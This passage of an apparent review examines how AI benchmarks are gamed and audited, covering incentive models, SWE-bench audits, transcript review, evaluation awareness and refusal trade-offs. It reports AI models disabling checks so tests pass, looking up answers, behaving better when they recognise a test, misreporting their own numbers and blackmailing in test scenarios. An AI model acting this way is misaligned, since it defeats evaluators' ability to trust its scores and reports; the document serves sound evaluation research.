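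Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities get too little effort when total effort is fixed, returns to effort diminish and every quality gets some effort. But they compare the outcome with an ideal division of effort, not with what would happen without evaluation, so the proof doesn't show that adding a test makes anything worse. They also concede that the neglect is milder when work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

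The proof covers fewer kinds of evaluation than the paper suggests, because it treats an evaluation as separate readings of $K$ qualities. A single score that combined all $N$ qualities with the right weights would lead to the ideal division of effort, so the compression into one dimension that Wang and Huang object to is not always harmful. In practice, nobody knows the right weights or can measure every quality.

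They also argue that the problem grows as models get more tools, because pairs of tools can interact and each interaction can go wrong in its own way. With $T$ tools, they assume at least

$$T+\alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

qualities to check, where $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that interact. If all pairs interact, that is 55 for ten tools and 5,050 for a hundred. An evaluator who could afford three checks per tool would cover 55% of the qualities in the smaller system and 6% in the larger one. The argument needs $\alpha$ to stay constant as tools are added, and in practice many tools may never meet in the same task. Coverage also counts every interaction equally, whereas a sensible evaluator would check the dangerous ones first. Wang and Huang suggest an experiment, which is to give the same model more tools and see whether the qualities that nobody tests get worse.

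### Why a leaderboard may never settle

A small gain in score can be worth a lot if it moves a model up a place on a leaderboard. Chen and colleagues study developers who can pay for extra training on the kind of task in a benchmark. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no developer could do better by changing only its own spending.

Suppose model A deserves 80 points and model B deserves 79, each extra point costs 1, and first place is worth 10 more than second. If neither developer spends anything, B's developer can take first place for slightly more than 1. A's developer responds, and the two outbid each other until first place is no longer worth the cost to B's developer, which stops spending. A's developer can then stop too, which lets B's developer take first place for slightly more than 1 again. At every pair of spending levels, at least one developer would gain by changing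 its own. If first place were worth only 0.5 more than second, B's developer would never start spending, and the ranking would stay correct.

Chen and colleagues prove that no stable outcome (Nash equilibrium) exists if, at any point in the ranking, overtaking the next model costs less than the extra reward. They also prove that in any stable outcome, nobody trains specially for the benchmark and the models rank in order of quality, provided that ties don't favour the weaker model. The conference abstract of *Leaderboard Incentives* overstates the first result by saying that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, without mentioning the condition about cost. The proof of that result also assumes that each developer settles on a definite amount of spending, so developers that vary their spending at random might still reach an equilibrium.

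The condition is plausible for leading models, which often score very similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were only 0.37 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so a little extra training might have reversed their order.

Under the proposed remedy, tune-before-test, the evaluator trains every submitted model on the same benchmark material before testing it. Because further training brings diminishing returns, a developer then gains little from preparing in advance. With enough of this shared training, no developer benefits from overtaking another, and Chen and colleagues prove that the stable outcome returns. The proof assumes that better models keep their advantage as training continues, and that catching up doesn't get easier for a weaker model at higher scores.

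They checked these assumptions on Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, using size as a stand-in for quality. When the evaluator had done no training, 18 extra training steps by a developer could change the ranking on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. When the evaluator had trained for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed 384,668. They trained the models for only about 3,000 steps, however, and got the larger number by extending a fitted curve more than a hundred times beyond the data. The result supports the claim that overtaking gets much harder, but the exact number is unreliable.

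Tune-before-test requires the evaluator to train each model, which is easy with open models but otherwise needs the developer's cooperation. It is also a poor fit for many safety tests. If the evaluator first trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, the result shows how well the model learns to refuse, but customers need to know how the model they are buying behaves.

### How much each item should count

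Most benchmarks give every question equal weight. Haupt and colleagues adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to calculate better weights, on the assumption that a developer will respond to whatever weights the designer chooses. With one item, the best weight is

$$v^*=\frac{x\,w}{x+r s}$$

where $w$ is the item's value to society, $x$ is how easily the developer can improve on it, $s$ is the noise in the result and $r$ is the developer's dislike of risk. An item with a value of 1 and an improvability of 1 should get a weight of 0.8 if $rs$ is 0.25, but only 0.2 if $rs$ is 4. With a very noisy item, a developer may invest in real improvement and see no change in its score.

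With several items, the formula becomes $v^*=(M+r\Sigma)^{-1}Mw$. The matrix $M$ describes how easily the developer can improve on each item and how work on one affects the others, and $\Sigma$ describes the noise. In the coding and honesty example, suppose the coding score is exact and the honesty score is noisy:

| Noise in the honesty score ($rs$) | Best reward for the coding score | Best reward for the honesty score | Coding effort | Honesty effort |
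|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

When honesty gets harder to measure, the best reward for coding falls as well, even though the coding score is still exact. The last row matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's result for a quality that nobody can measure. So the right weight for a capability test depends partly on how good the safety tests are.

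Haupt and colleagues then estimated value, improvability and noise for questions in OLMES, a collection of standard tests. They measured value by surveying 1,500 workers about which of their tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. On this measure, every mathematics question in their sample was worse than at least one general-knowledge question. For half of the questions in the improvability analysis, the cheapest way to improve performance was to train on example answers. The median cost was about 29 times as high for questions where the cheapest way was pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Weighting all questions equally may therefore push developers to focus on those they can improve with a few more example answers.

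The audit by Haupt and colleagues is a demonstration. They did not calculate final weights that a benchmark could adopt, and their survey leaves out consumers, scientific users and safety. They estimated improvability on a model with 4 billion parameters and noise on a model from a different family with 410 million, both far smaller than leading models. A designer may also have little influence over the weights that developers respond to. If a composite score gives mathematics a low weight but customers still care about the separate mathematics result, developers will work on mathematics.

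### Tests that developers can't predict

If developers know exactly what a test contains, the test gives them no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer who may know of others. They prove that for any fixed set of tasks the evaluator publishes, there could be tasks missing from it that would make the developer's best response bad for society.

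One proposed solution is for the evaluator to pick one task at random and keep it secret until the developer has finished its model. The developer then aims for the best average score over the tasks it thinks might come up, which may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The method therefore works partly because developers overestimate what evaluators know.

The loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

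$$4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi)$$

where $B$ is the largest gap in score that any task can produce between two models, $\mu$ gives each task's real importance and $\tilde\pi$ gives the developer's beliefs about what will come up. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. If four tasks are equally important and the developer expects them with probabilities of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, the distance is 0.1. The loss is then at most $0.4B$, or 40 points on a test scored from 0 to 100. That is a weak guarantee for beliefs that are nearly right. Since the loss can never exceed $B$, the bound is uninformative once the distance reaches 0.25.

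The guarantee also wears off as the developer sees more tests. If the evaluator reveals $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds and there are $|F|$ tasks in all, the bound becomes

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+|F|}$$

This assumes that the developer knows of every task and starts with correct beliefs about their importance. With 400 tasks and eight revealed per round, the bound is $0.08B$ after one round and $0.67B$ after ten. By the 17th round it exceeds $B$ and no longer guarantees anything. Revealing one task per round would postpone that to the 134th round, but a score based on one task is too noisy to rank models reliably.

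Truong and colleagues found that evaluators can escape this dilemma by continually finding and filling gaps in their tests, for example after users report failures. In their simulation, based on the results of 48 AI models on the MMLU-Pro test, the evaluator knew of only four of the eight skills that mattered. The developer's model drifted further from what society needed unless the evaluator corrected the test, in which case the loss peaked and then fell. The worst results came from publishing many tasks and updating them slowly, which Truong and colleagues describe as usual for many benchmarks.

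A developer can't keep a randomly chosen test secret from itself, so secret random testing won't work for most of the tests in a system card unless the developer lets someone else choose the tasks. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to check whether the tests are any good.

### How well the models fit the AI market

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a single employer sets the reward, but AI developers are rewarded by customers, investors and regulators, who can change their minds about a company. A firm that buys a model because of an inflated coding score will probably notice within weeks, so reputation should limit inflation of qualities that customers can check. Reputation is much weaker protection against misleading indicators of rare dangers, because an ordinary customer may never discover that a model could help someone build a weapon.

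Some safety work doesn't depend on rewards, because the people doing it think it matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that workers will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. In their builder example, a bonus for speed displaces this work. Even a developer with sincere safety staff may therefore neglect unmeasured qualities when competition on a benchmark becomes intense.

In these models, the best reward also depends on how hard each quality is to improve and how work on one affects the other, which outsiders don't know. The best reward for the coding score is 0.5 if coding and honesty are substitutes, as in the original example, but 1.5 if they are complements with an interaction of −½. Haupt and colleagues estimated how hard it is to improve on individual questions, but not how work on one question affects another. Developers could find out more by shifting resources between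 teams and measuring both qualities, though they would have little reason to publish a result that led to tougher tests.

Competition between developers changes the rewards. Wang and Huang, like Truong and colleagues, consider only one agent, and Haupt and colleagues discuss rivals only in an appendix. Chen and colleagues model rivals, but they assume that developers know the quality of one another's models, which is unrealistic before a release. Their most useful practical result, which probably doesn't depend on that assumption, is that developers gain the most from training for a benchmark when a rival is just ahead or just behind. A narrow lead therefore deserves extra suspicion, even when it is too large to be due to chance.

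## How gaming is detected

A surprisingly good score can have three causes that are hard for outsiders to tell apart. The developer may have trained the model for the test, on its questions or on others in the same format. The model may have cheated during the test, for example by looking up the answers. Or the test may be broken and accept wrong answers. A broken test can also reject right answers, so fixing it sometimes raises scores.

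The causes can also combine. If a test requires something its instructions never mention, a model that works only from the instructions will fail, while one whose training data included the answer may pass.

| What the evaluator does | Sign of gaming | Innocent cause that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Compares old questions with fresh ones of the same kind | Lower score on the fresh ones | The fresh questions are harder |
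| Compares public questions with private ones | Lower score on the private ones | The private questions come from harder material |
| Asks the model to recite the answers | Word-for-word recall | The answers were on websites that most developers train on |
| Reads transcripts, the records of what a model did | Shortcuts to the answer | Unclear rules |
| Counts results near a danger threshold | Many just below it, few just above | Models are improving and haven't reached it yet |
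| Checks whether an indicator still predicts its goal | Weaker prediction once a good score pays | Models have become too similar to rank |

### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt (2003) tested a method of this kind in Chicago's public schools, where exam results decided which schools went on probation and which pupils had to attend summer school. They looked for unusual jumps in scores together with suspicious answers, such as identical blocks of answers across a class, or pupils who got the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. They estimated that teachers or administrators seriously cheated in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year.

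In 2002 the school district let Jacob and Levitt check their method for detecting cheating by teachers by retesting 117 classrooms, 76 of them under suspicion. Pupils took a different version of the exam three to four weeks after the first, and this time specially trained staff guarded the answer sheets. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the changes in scores on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

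| Classrooms | Change in reading score on the retest |
|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers only | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusations | −6.8 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | −2.3 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | Small rise |

The last two rows are the controls. Pupils may have tried less hard on the retest because staff told them it didn't count, and classes with unusually good first results tend to do worse the second time by chance. Both effects should also have lowered the scores of classes with large gains and ordinary answers, but those classes kept their gains in reading and lost only 3.3 points in mathematics, while the two main groups of suspected classes lost more than 10.

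In reading, no class in that control group lost more than 7 points, while over 80% of the most suspicious classes did. Accusing only classes that lost more than 7 points would therefore have cleared all of these controls, but also up to a fifth of the most suspicious classes, some of which may have been innocent. Jacob and Levitt expected false accusations to fall mostly on classes with large real gains, because the method treats a large gain as a warning sign. An AI developer with an unusually good new model would face the same risk of false accusation.

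Even a fairly accurate method can produce many false accusations when cheating is rare. Suppose 5% of classrooms cheat, and a method catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. Only 46% of the flagged classrooms would have cheated. A clean result would be more reliable, since only about 1% of the cleared classrooms would have cheated.

### Fresh and private questions

An evaluator can copy the Chicago design by giving old and fresh questions to the suspected model and to control models that finished training before the old questions appeared online. The estimated inflation is

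$$(\text{old score}-\text{fresh score})_{\text{suspect}}-(\text{old score}-\text{fresh score})_{\text{controls}}$$

If the suspect model's score falls from 85% to 75% and the controls' scores fall from 60% to 56%, the estimated effect of gaming is 6 points. The other 4 points of the suspect's drop probably come from harder questions, although the same increase in difficulty may not lower the scores of strong and weak models equally.

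The evaluator needs a lot of questions. With 200 old and 200 fresh questions and scores near 80%, the gap between a single model's old and fresh scores has a standard error of 4 points, before adding noise from the controls. A test of that size would often miss an inflation of 5 points. The comparison also mainly detects memorised questions, because a model trained on the format will do well on fresh questions in that format too.

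The 2026 US mathematics olympiad is a simple example of testing with fresh questions. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a blog post, notes that the olympiad took place after Claude Opus 4.8's training data ended. The model therefore can't have memorised the answers, and it scored 96.7%, against 69.3% for its predecessor. But without matched scores on older olympiads, the result doesn't show how much memorisation inflated the older scores, if at all.

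Keeping test questions private makes it harder to train a model on the answers, but an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's own service sends the developer the questions. Private questions also do little to prevent cheating during a test. In the US government's review of agent tests, described below, the highest rate of successful cheating was on a test with some private tasks.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

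SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test that Liu and Han used, has 500 problems and checks each fix with tests the model can't see. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having experts remove faulty problems from an older set. By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of these had tests that required an unstated detail, such as a particular function name (35.5% of the 138), or tests that checked for features the problem description didn't mention (18.8%).

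The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test. The flawed problems found number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If none of the 82 can be solved fairly, a model that fairly solved all the others would score about 84%, three points above the best score at the time. The true number of flawed problems could be higher, because the audit left out problems that o3 solved consistently, and tests that accept wrong solutions would have been easiest to find there.

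OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but that wasn't in the problem description. It had apparently learned about the parameter from the software's release notes.

To look for memorised answers more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text word for word for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so a second AI judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI gives no error rate for this method. Asking about problems that appeared after a model's training ended would be one way to measure false alarms.

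Word-for-word recall of the fixes is strong evidence that a model saw them in training, but weak evidence that its developer meant to game the test, because the fixes are in public code that developers have ordinary reasons to train on. A lack of recall isn't strong evidence that a model never saw the fixes, since it may benefit from an answer without being able to recite it.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited this test as well and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the test), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were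 broken.

If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 72.6%. The best model scored 7.7 points higher, so at least that much of its score must come from broken tasks. With the engineers' figure, the minimum is 14.4 points. Tests that accept incomplete solutions can explain at most 4.1 points of the first minimum and 9.4 of the second, leaving roughly 4 or 5 points unexplained. The model may have worked out the hidden requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them, or the reviewers may have been too strict. OpenAI had earlier found much less memorisation on this test than on SWE-bench Verified.

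OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, and it chose when to audit them and what counted as broken. But it published evidence that its own model had memorised material and withdrew its recommendation, which makes the audits more credible. An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. If tasks whose tests check too little aren't counted as broken, OpenAI's two figures are about 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

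### Reading transcripts for loopholes

Models can cheat in agentic tests because they have tools, such as web access and the ability to run code. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test implements it. This applies whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

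| Test | How models cheated | Transcripts with a successful cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Found solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, on known security flaws | Overloaded the server instead of using the flaw | 4.8% |

CAISI had three AI models review each transcript and rate their confidence that cheating had occurred from 1 to 10. It counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). People then checked every successful cheat, so the table should contain few false alarms. The rates are lower bounds, though, because the models may have missed cases, and nobody knows how many.

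Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle, but CAISI never saw a guess succeed. A low rate of successful cheating may therefore mean only that the test was hard to cheat on.

Unclear rules can make honest work look like cheating. CAISI told models not to look up "any additional information" about a security flaw, although its staff thought it reasonable to download and inspect the source code. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that clearer rules reduced false alarms.

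Evaluators can also look for cheating without reading transcripts. NIST's *Background* cites a finding by the company Scale AI that blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%. Some of that drop could come from losing access to legitimate information on the site. A task that nobody can solve honestly avoids this doubt, because any pass must involve a shortcut. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built such tasks from common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated on most of them.

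*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes a program that scored 100% on six of eight agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. This shows that the scoring had serious loopholes, but not that any published score came from exploiting them.

The models in CAISI's review date from 2025 or earlier. More recently, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that the rate of attempts was 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates include failed attempts, so they don't show that successful cheating has become more common since CAISI's review.

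Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those scores.

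A better detector can find gaming in transcripts that had seemed clean. After Anthropic improved its detector for BrowseComp, a web-search test, it found three more unintended solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents working together, the detector flagged 11 solutions, but the system still solved eight of those problems when Anthropic reran them with the leaks removed. Marking every shortcut as a failure can therefore understate what a model can do. METR faced the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

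The number of transcripts also limits what a clean review can show. If a perfect detector finds no cheating in 300 randomly chosen transcripts, the true rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of transcripts). If the detector catches only half of all cases, the limit rises to 2%.

### Results near a threshold, and predictions that fail

Cheating should be most common where a small change in a result has large consequences. In Chicago, cheating became more likely when the district introduced probation for schools and stricter rules for promoting pupils. It increased most in the weakest classrooms, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*. A developer whose model scores near a danger threshold may have a similar incentive to obtain a slightly lower result.

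To detect gaming, an evaluator would collect many results and check whether unusually many fall just below the threshold. A single result, such as Anthropic's estimate of 1.88 for the pace of AI development against a threshold of 2, can't show such a pattern. Even five out of five results falling just below a threshold would be only moderate evidence, because this would happen about 3% of the time if honest results close to a threshold were equally likely to fall on either side. Developers publish few numerical results of this kind, and the test can't be used with verbal thresholds such as Anthropic's for novel weapons.

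Another sign of gaming is that an indicator no longer predicts what it used to. An evaluator could compare how well a coding score predicted success in real work before and after customers began to choose models by it. This comparison can reveal training for the test's format, which testing with new questions in the same format would miss. In a rough parallel from schools, Jacob and Levitt cite studies in which much of the improvement on high-stakes tests did not carry over to other tests of the same skills.

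A score can become a worse predictor of real performance without any gaming, because models have become more alike. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.8 with real performance across a wide range of models. If the spread of scores shrinks to a third and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to about 0.4. An evaluator must therefore compare groups of models with a similar spread of scores. If the correlation does not fall, the score still ranks models usefully, although all the scores may be inflated by the same amount.

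### When models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness can affect many safety indicators at once. Suppose a safe model passes each of ten tests with probability 0.95, and an unsafe model passes each with probability 0.95 if it recognises the test and 0.5 if it doesn't. If the unsafe model recognised none of the tests, ten passes would have a likelihood ratio of about 613 in favour of safety.

If the unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising each test separately, the ratio falls to about 15. If instead there is a 50% chance that it recognises all ten, perhaps because they share a style, the ratio is

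$$\frac{0.95^{10}}{0.5\times0.95^{10}+0.5\times0.5^{10}}\approx 2.0$$

More tests in that style could never raise it above 2. Agreement between the tests would then be weak evidence of safety, even if every developer had honestly reported every result.

Real models probably fall between the two cases. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of awareness barely correlate in open models, so a model that reacts to one kind of test may not react to another.

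Leading models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. The result depends on the questions asked and on which model produced the transcripts, and it does not show whether models notice tests unprompted.

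OpenAI compared a safety test, which measured whether models heeded warnings, with similar cases from real use of its coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that six models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, against 5% to 24% of the real ones. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 points. Models that guessed the test's purpose correctly succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look less safe as well as safer, though OpenAI's researchers caution that the test and real cases were only roughly matched.

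For its newest models, Anthropic reports how often evaluation awareness seems to influence behaviour, but much less about how large the effect is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a rate of 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In these transcripts, an AI judge linked internal signs of awareness to a specific choice the model made. cheema complains that the system card gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

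Anthropic tried to measure the effect in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by suppressing the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse, while other tests changed little. This suggests the audit made the model look slightly safer than it was. Anthropic also offered an innocent explanation, that the model may use the same signals to recognise misuse outside tests.

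A model's awareness that it is being tested can also hide cheating from the tests meant to detect it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). Across a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 had cheated far less than other models (about 10% of the time, against 30% for Opus 5.5), yet it still exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls them very tentative. At first peralice thought the graders had wrongly accused Fable 5.2, because its explanations sounded honest, but the numbers it gave didn't match those in its code.

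## When a scorecard can show a trade-off

A score can be accurate and free of gaming without showing what the developer gave up to get it. Training a model to refuse more dangerous requests may also make it refuse more harmless ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. How much helpfulness is lost for extra safety depends on the trade-off curve, the set of best combinations of safety and helpfulness that a developer can reach when more of one means less of the other. A system card that gives one refusal rate for harmful requests and one for harmless requests shows only the point on that curve that the developer picked.

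### Two refusal rates and the curve behind them

Suppose that hypothetical model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, while hypothetical model B refuses 85% and 4%. Model A may look safer only because its developer made it stricter.

The equal-variance normal model, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates strictness from skill. It assumes that an AI model gives every request a danger rating and refuses everything above a cut-off. The ratings of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those of harmful requests have the same spread but a higher mean, $d$. The larger $d$ is, the better the model tells the two kinds apart. If it refuses a share $H$ of harmful requests and a share $F$ of harmless ones, then

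$$d = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations from the mean, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.95)=1.645$. For A, $d$ is 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49. For B it is 1.036 + 1.751, or about 2.79. B is therefore better at recognising danger, and A is only stricter.

Moving the cut-off changes both refusal rates but not $d$, so the formula also gives the rest of each curve.

| Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused by A | Harmful requests refused by B |
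|---|---|---|
| 4% | 77% | 85% (published) |
| 10% | 89% | 93% |
| 20% | 95% (published) | 97% |

If B's developer made it strict enough to refuse 20% of harmless requests, as A does, B would refuse about 97% of harmful ones. Under these assumptions, B beats A at every level of strictness.

A buyer can't tell from the curve alone which setting is better. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests A answers 0.5 harmful ones on average and B answers 1.5. A also refuses about 1,600 more harmless requests than B. Those extra refusals are clearly worth accepting if the harmful requests are for help making a bioweapon, but not if they are for rude poems.

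The 97% figure depends on B's ratings of harmful and harmless requests being equally spread out. If its ratings of harmful requests were 1.5 times as spread out, B would refuse only about 95% of them at A's level of strictness, and if the spread were wide enough, B would do worse than A. Readers can't estimate the spread from one published pair, but they could with results at a second setting. Results at a third would let them test whether the normal model fits.

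B's advantage could also easily be sampling noise. With 200 requests of each kind, the gap of 0.30 between the two values of $d$ has a standard error of about 0.26. With 1,000 of each, the standard error falls to 0.12.

### Comparing models can hide a trade-off or invent one

Readers who have results for only one setting per model tend to compare different models, or a model with its predecessor. General progress can then hide a trade-off. For example, an old model might refuse 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while its successor refuses 92% and 4%. Both figures have improved, so the developer can truthfully claim gains in safety and usefulness. But the successor has a $d$ of about 3.16, so if it refused 10% of harmless requests, as the old model did, it would refuse 97% of harmful ones. The developer used most of the progress to reduce needless refusals, and 8% of harmful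 requests get through instead of 3%.

The same thing happens across a whole market. Let $c$ be a model's general capability and $u$ its developer's choice between two goods, with scores of $c+u$ on one and $c-u$ on the other. At any given capability, a point gained on one score costs a point on the other. If $c$ and $u$ are unrelated, the correlation between the scores is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2-\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

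If capability varies twice as much as developers' choices do, the correlation between the two scores is +0.6. A reader who plotted the scores would conclude that the two goods go together. The partial correlation explained earlier, which holds capability fixed, would reveal the trade-off, provided someone had measured capability well.

Release decisions can produce the opposite illusion. Suppose developers build equal numbers of four kinds of model: safe and useful, safe only, useful only, and neither. Safety and usefulness are then unrelated. If developers release everything except the last kind, the correlation among released models is −0.5, because a released model that isn't safe must be useful. This is called Berkson's paradox. If the two qualities are instead independent, normally distributed scores, and developers release the models with the highest combined scores, the correlation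 is −0.47 when they release the top half and −0.71 when they release the top tenth. An outsider who sees only the released models might conclude that making a model safer makes it less useful, even though the two qualities are unrelated across all the models built.

Testing one model at several settings avoids both problems, as long as the developer publishes every setting it tested. The model's general skill stays the same, and the published results include the failures.

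### An audit in which a trade-off disappeared

In July 2026 Wang and colleagues, whose results on correlation with capability appeared earlier, also encountered a false trade-off. They asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They tested up to 22 models from nine organisations on four benchmarks, using each benchmark's official code and scoring.

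| Benchmark | What the model faces | Models scored |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 571 records of agents' actions, to label safe or unsafe | 21 |
| InjecAgent | 300 cases with malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output | 22 |
| AgentHarm | 44 harmful tasks of several steps | 19 |
| AgentDojo | 100 cases with hidden instructions in a simulated workplace | 5 |

With 18 models, the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe on R-Judge had almost no correlation (+0.02) with its safety score on AgentHarm. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between caution and good judgement because models that avoided harmful tasks seemed more likely to judge safe records unsafe.

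Seven models were too few to show a trade-off between the two scores. Even if the scores were unrelated, a sample of seven would give a correlation of at least 0.64 in either direction about one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, about what chance alone would produce.

The figure of +0.02 is also uncertain. It moved between −0.22 and +0.39 when Wang and colleagues left out one organisation at a time, and a sample of 18 models is too small to distinguish a true value of −0.45 from one of +0.48. The audit therefore removes the evidence for this trade-off but doesn't show that none exists. They also tested directly for needless caution by asking models harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Models that did well on AgentHarm refused these no more often than others (a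 correlation of −0.01 across 17 models). But only two of the models tested refused more than 15% of the harmless questions, so there was little variation in refusal rates to explain.

AgentHarm also has a flaw that could make a trade-off appear where there is none, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but recognised only 4% of the safe records on R-Judge. It may be cautious, or it may just be bad at both tasks.

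A second apparent trade-off weakened in the same way. In fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak secrets, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. The correlation between knowledge and good behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, though the uncertainty range of the second figure includes the first. Among the four to eight models tested from each company, more knowledgeable ones behaved better at Anthropic and OpenAI but worse at Mistral and Qwen. Three models with similar knowledge scores, o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, avoided the harmful choice in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions respectively. Gaps this large would be hard to explain if knowledge forced a model to behave badly.

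The audit's firmest result concerns the way R-Judge turns two kinds of error into one score. Its headline measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, $\pi$. Its score is

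$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, the program scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and scored only 0.702. If 80% of the records were unsafe, the program would score 0.89. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

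The remaining results have several limits. The original panel dates from 2024 and 2025, and each model took each benchmark only once. Wang and colleagues planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and they treat all their analyses as exploratory. Some models also gave many unusable answers. On InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 32% of attacks when only valid answers are counted, 12% when invalid answers count as failures, and 74% when they count as successes. Because nobody varied a model's strictness, the audit could not trace the curve of any single model.

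### What refusal rates miss

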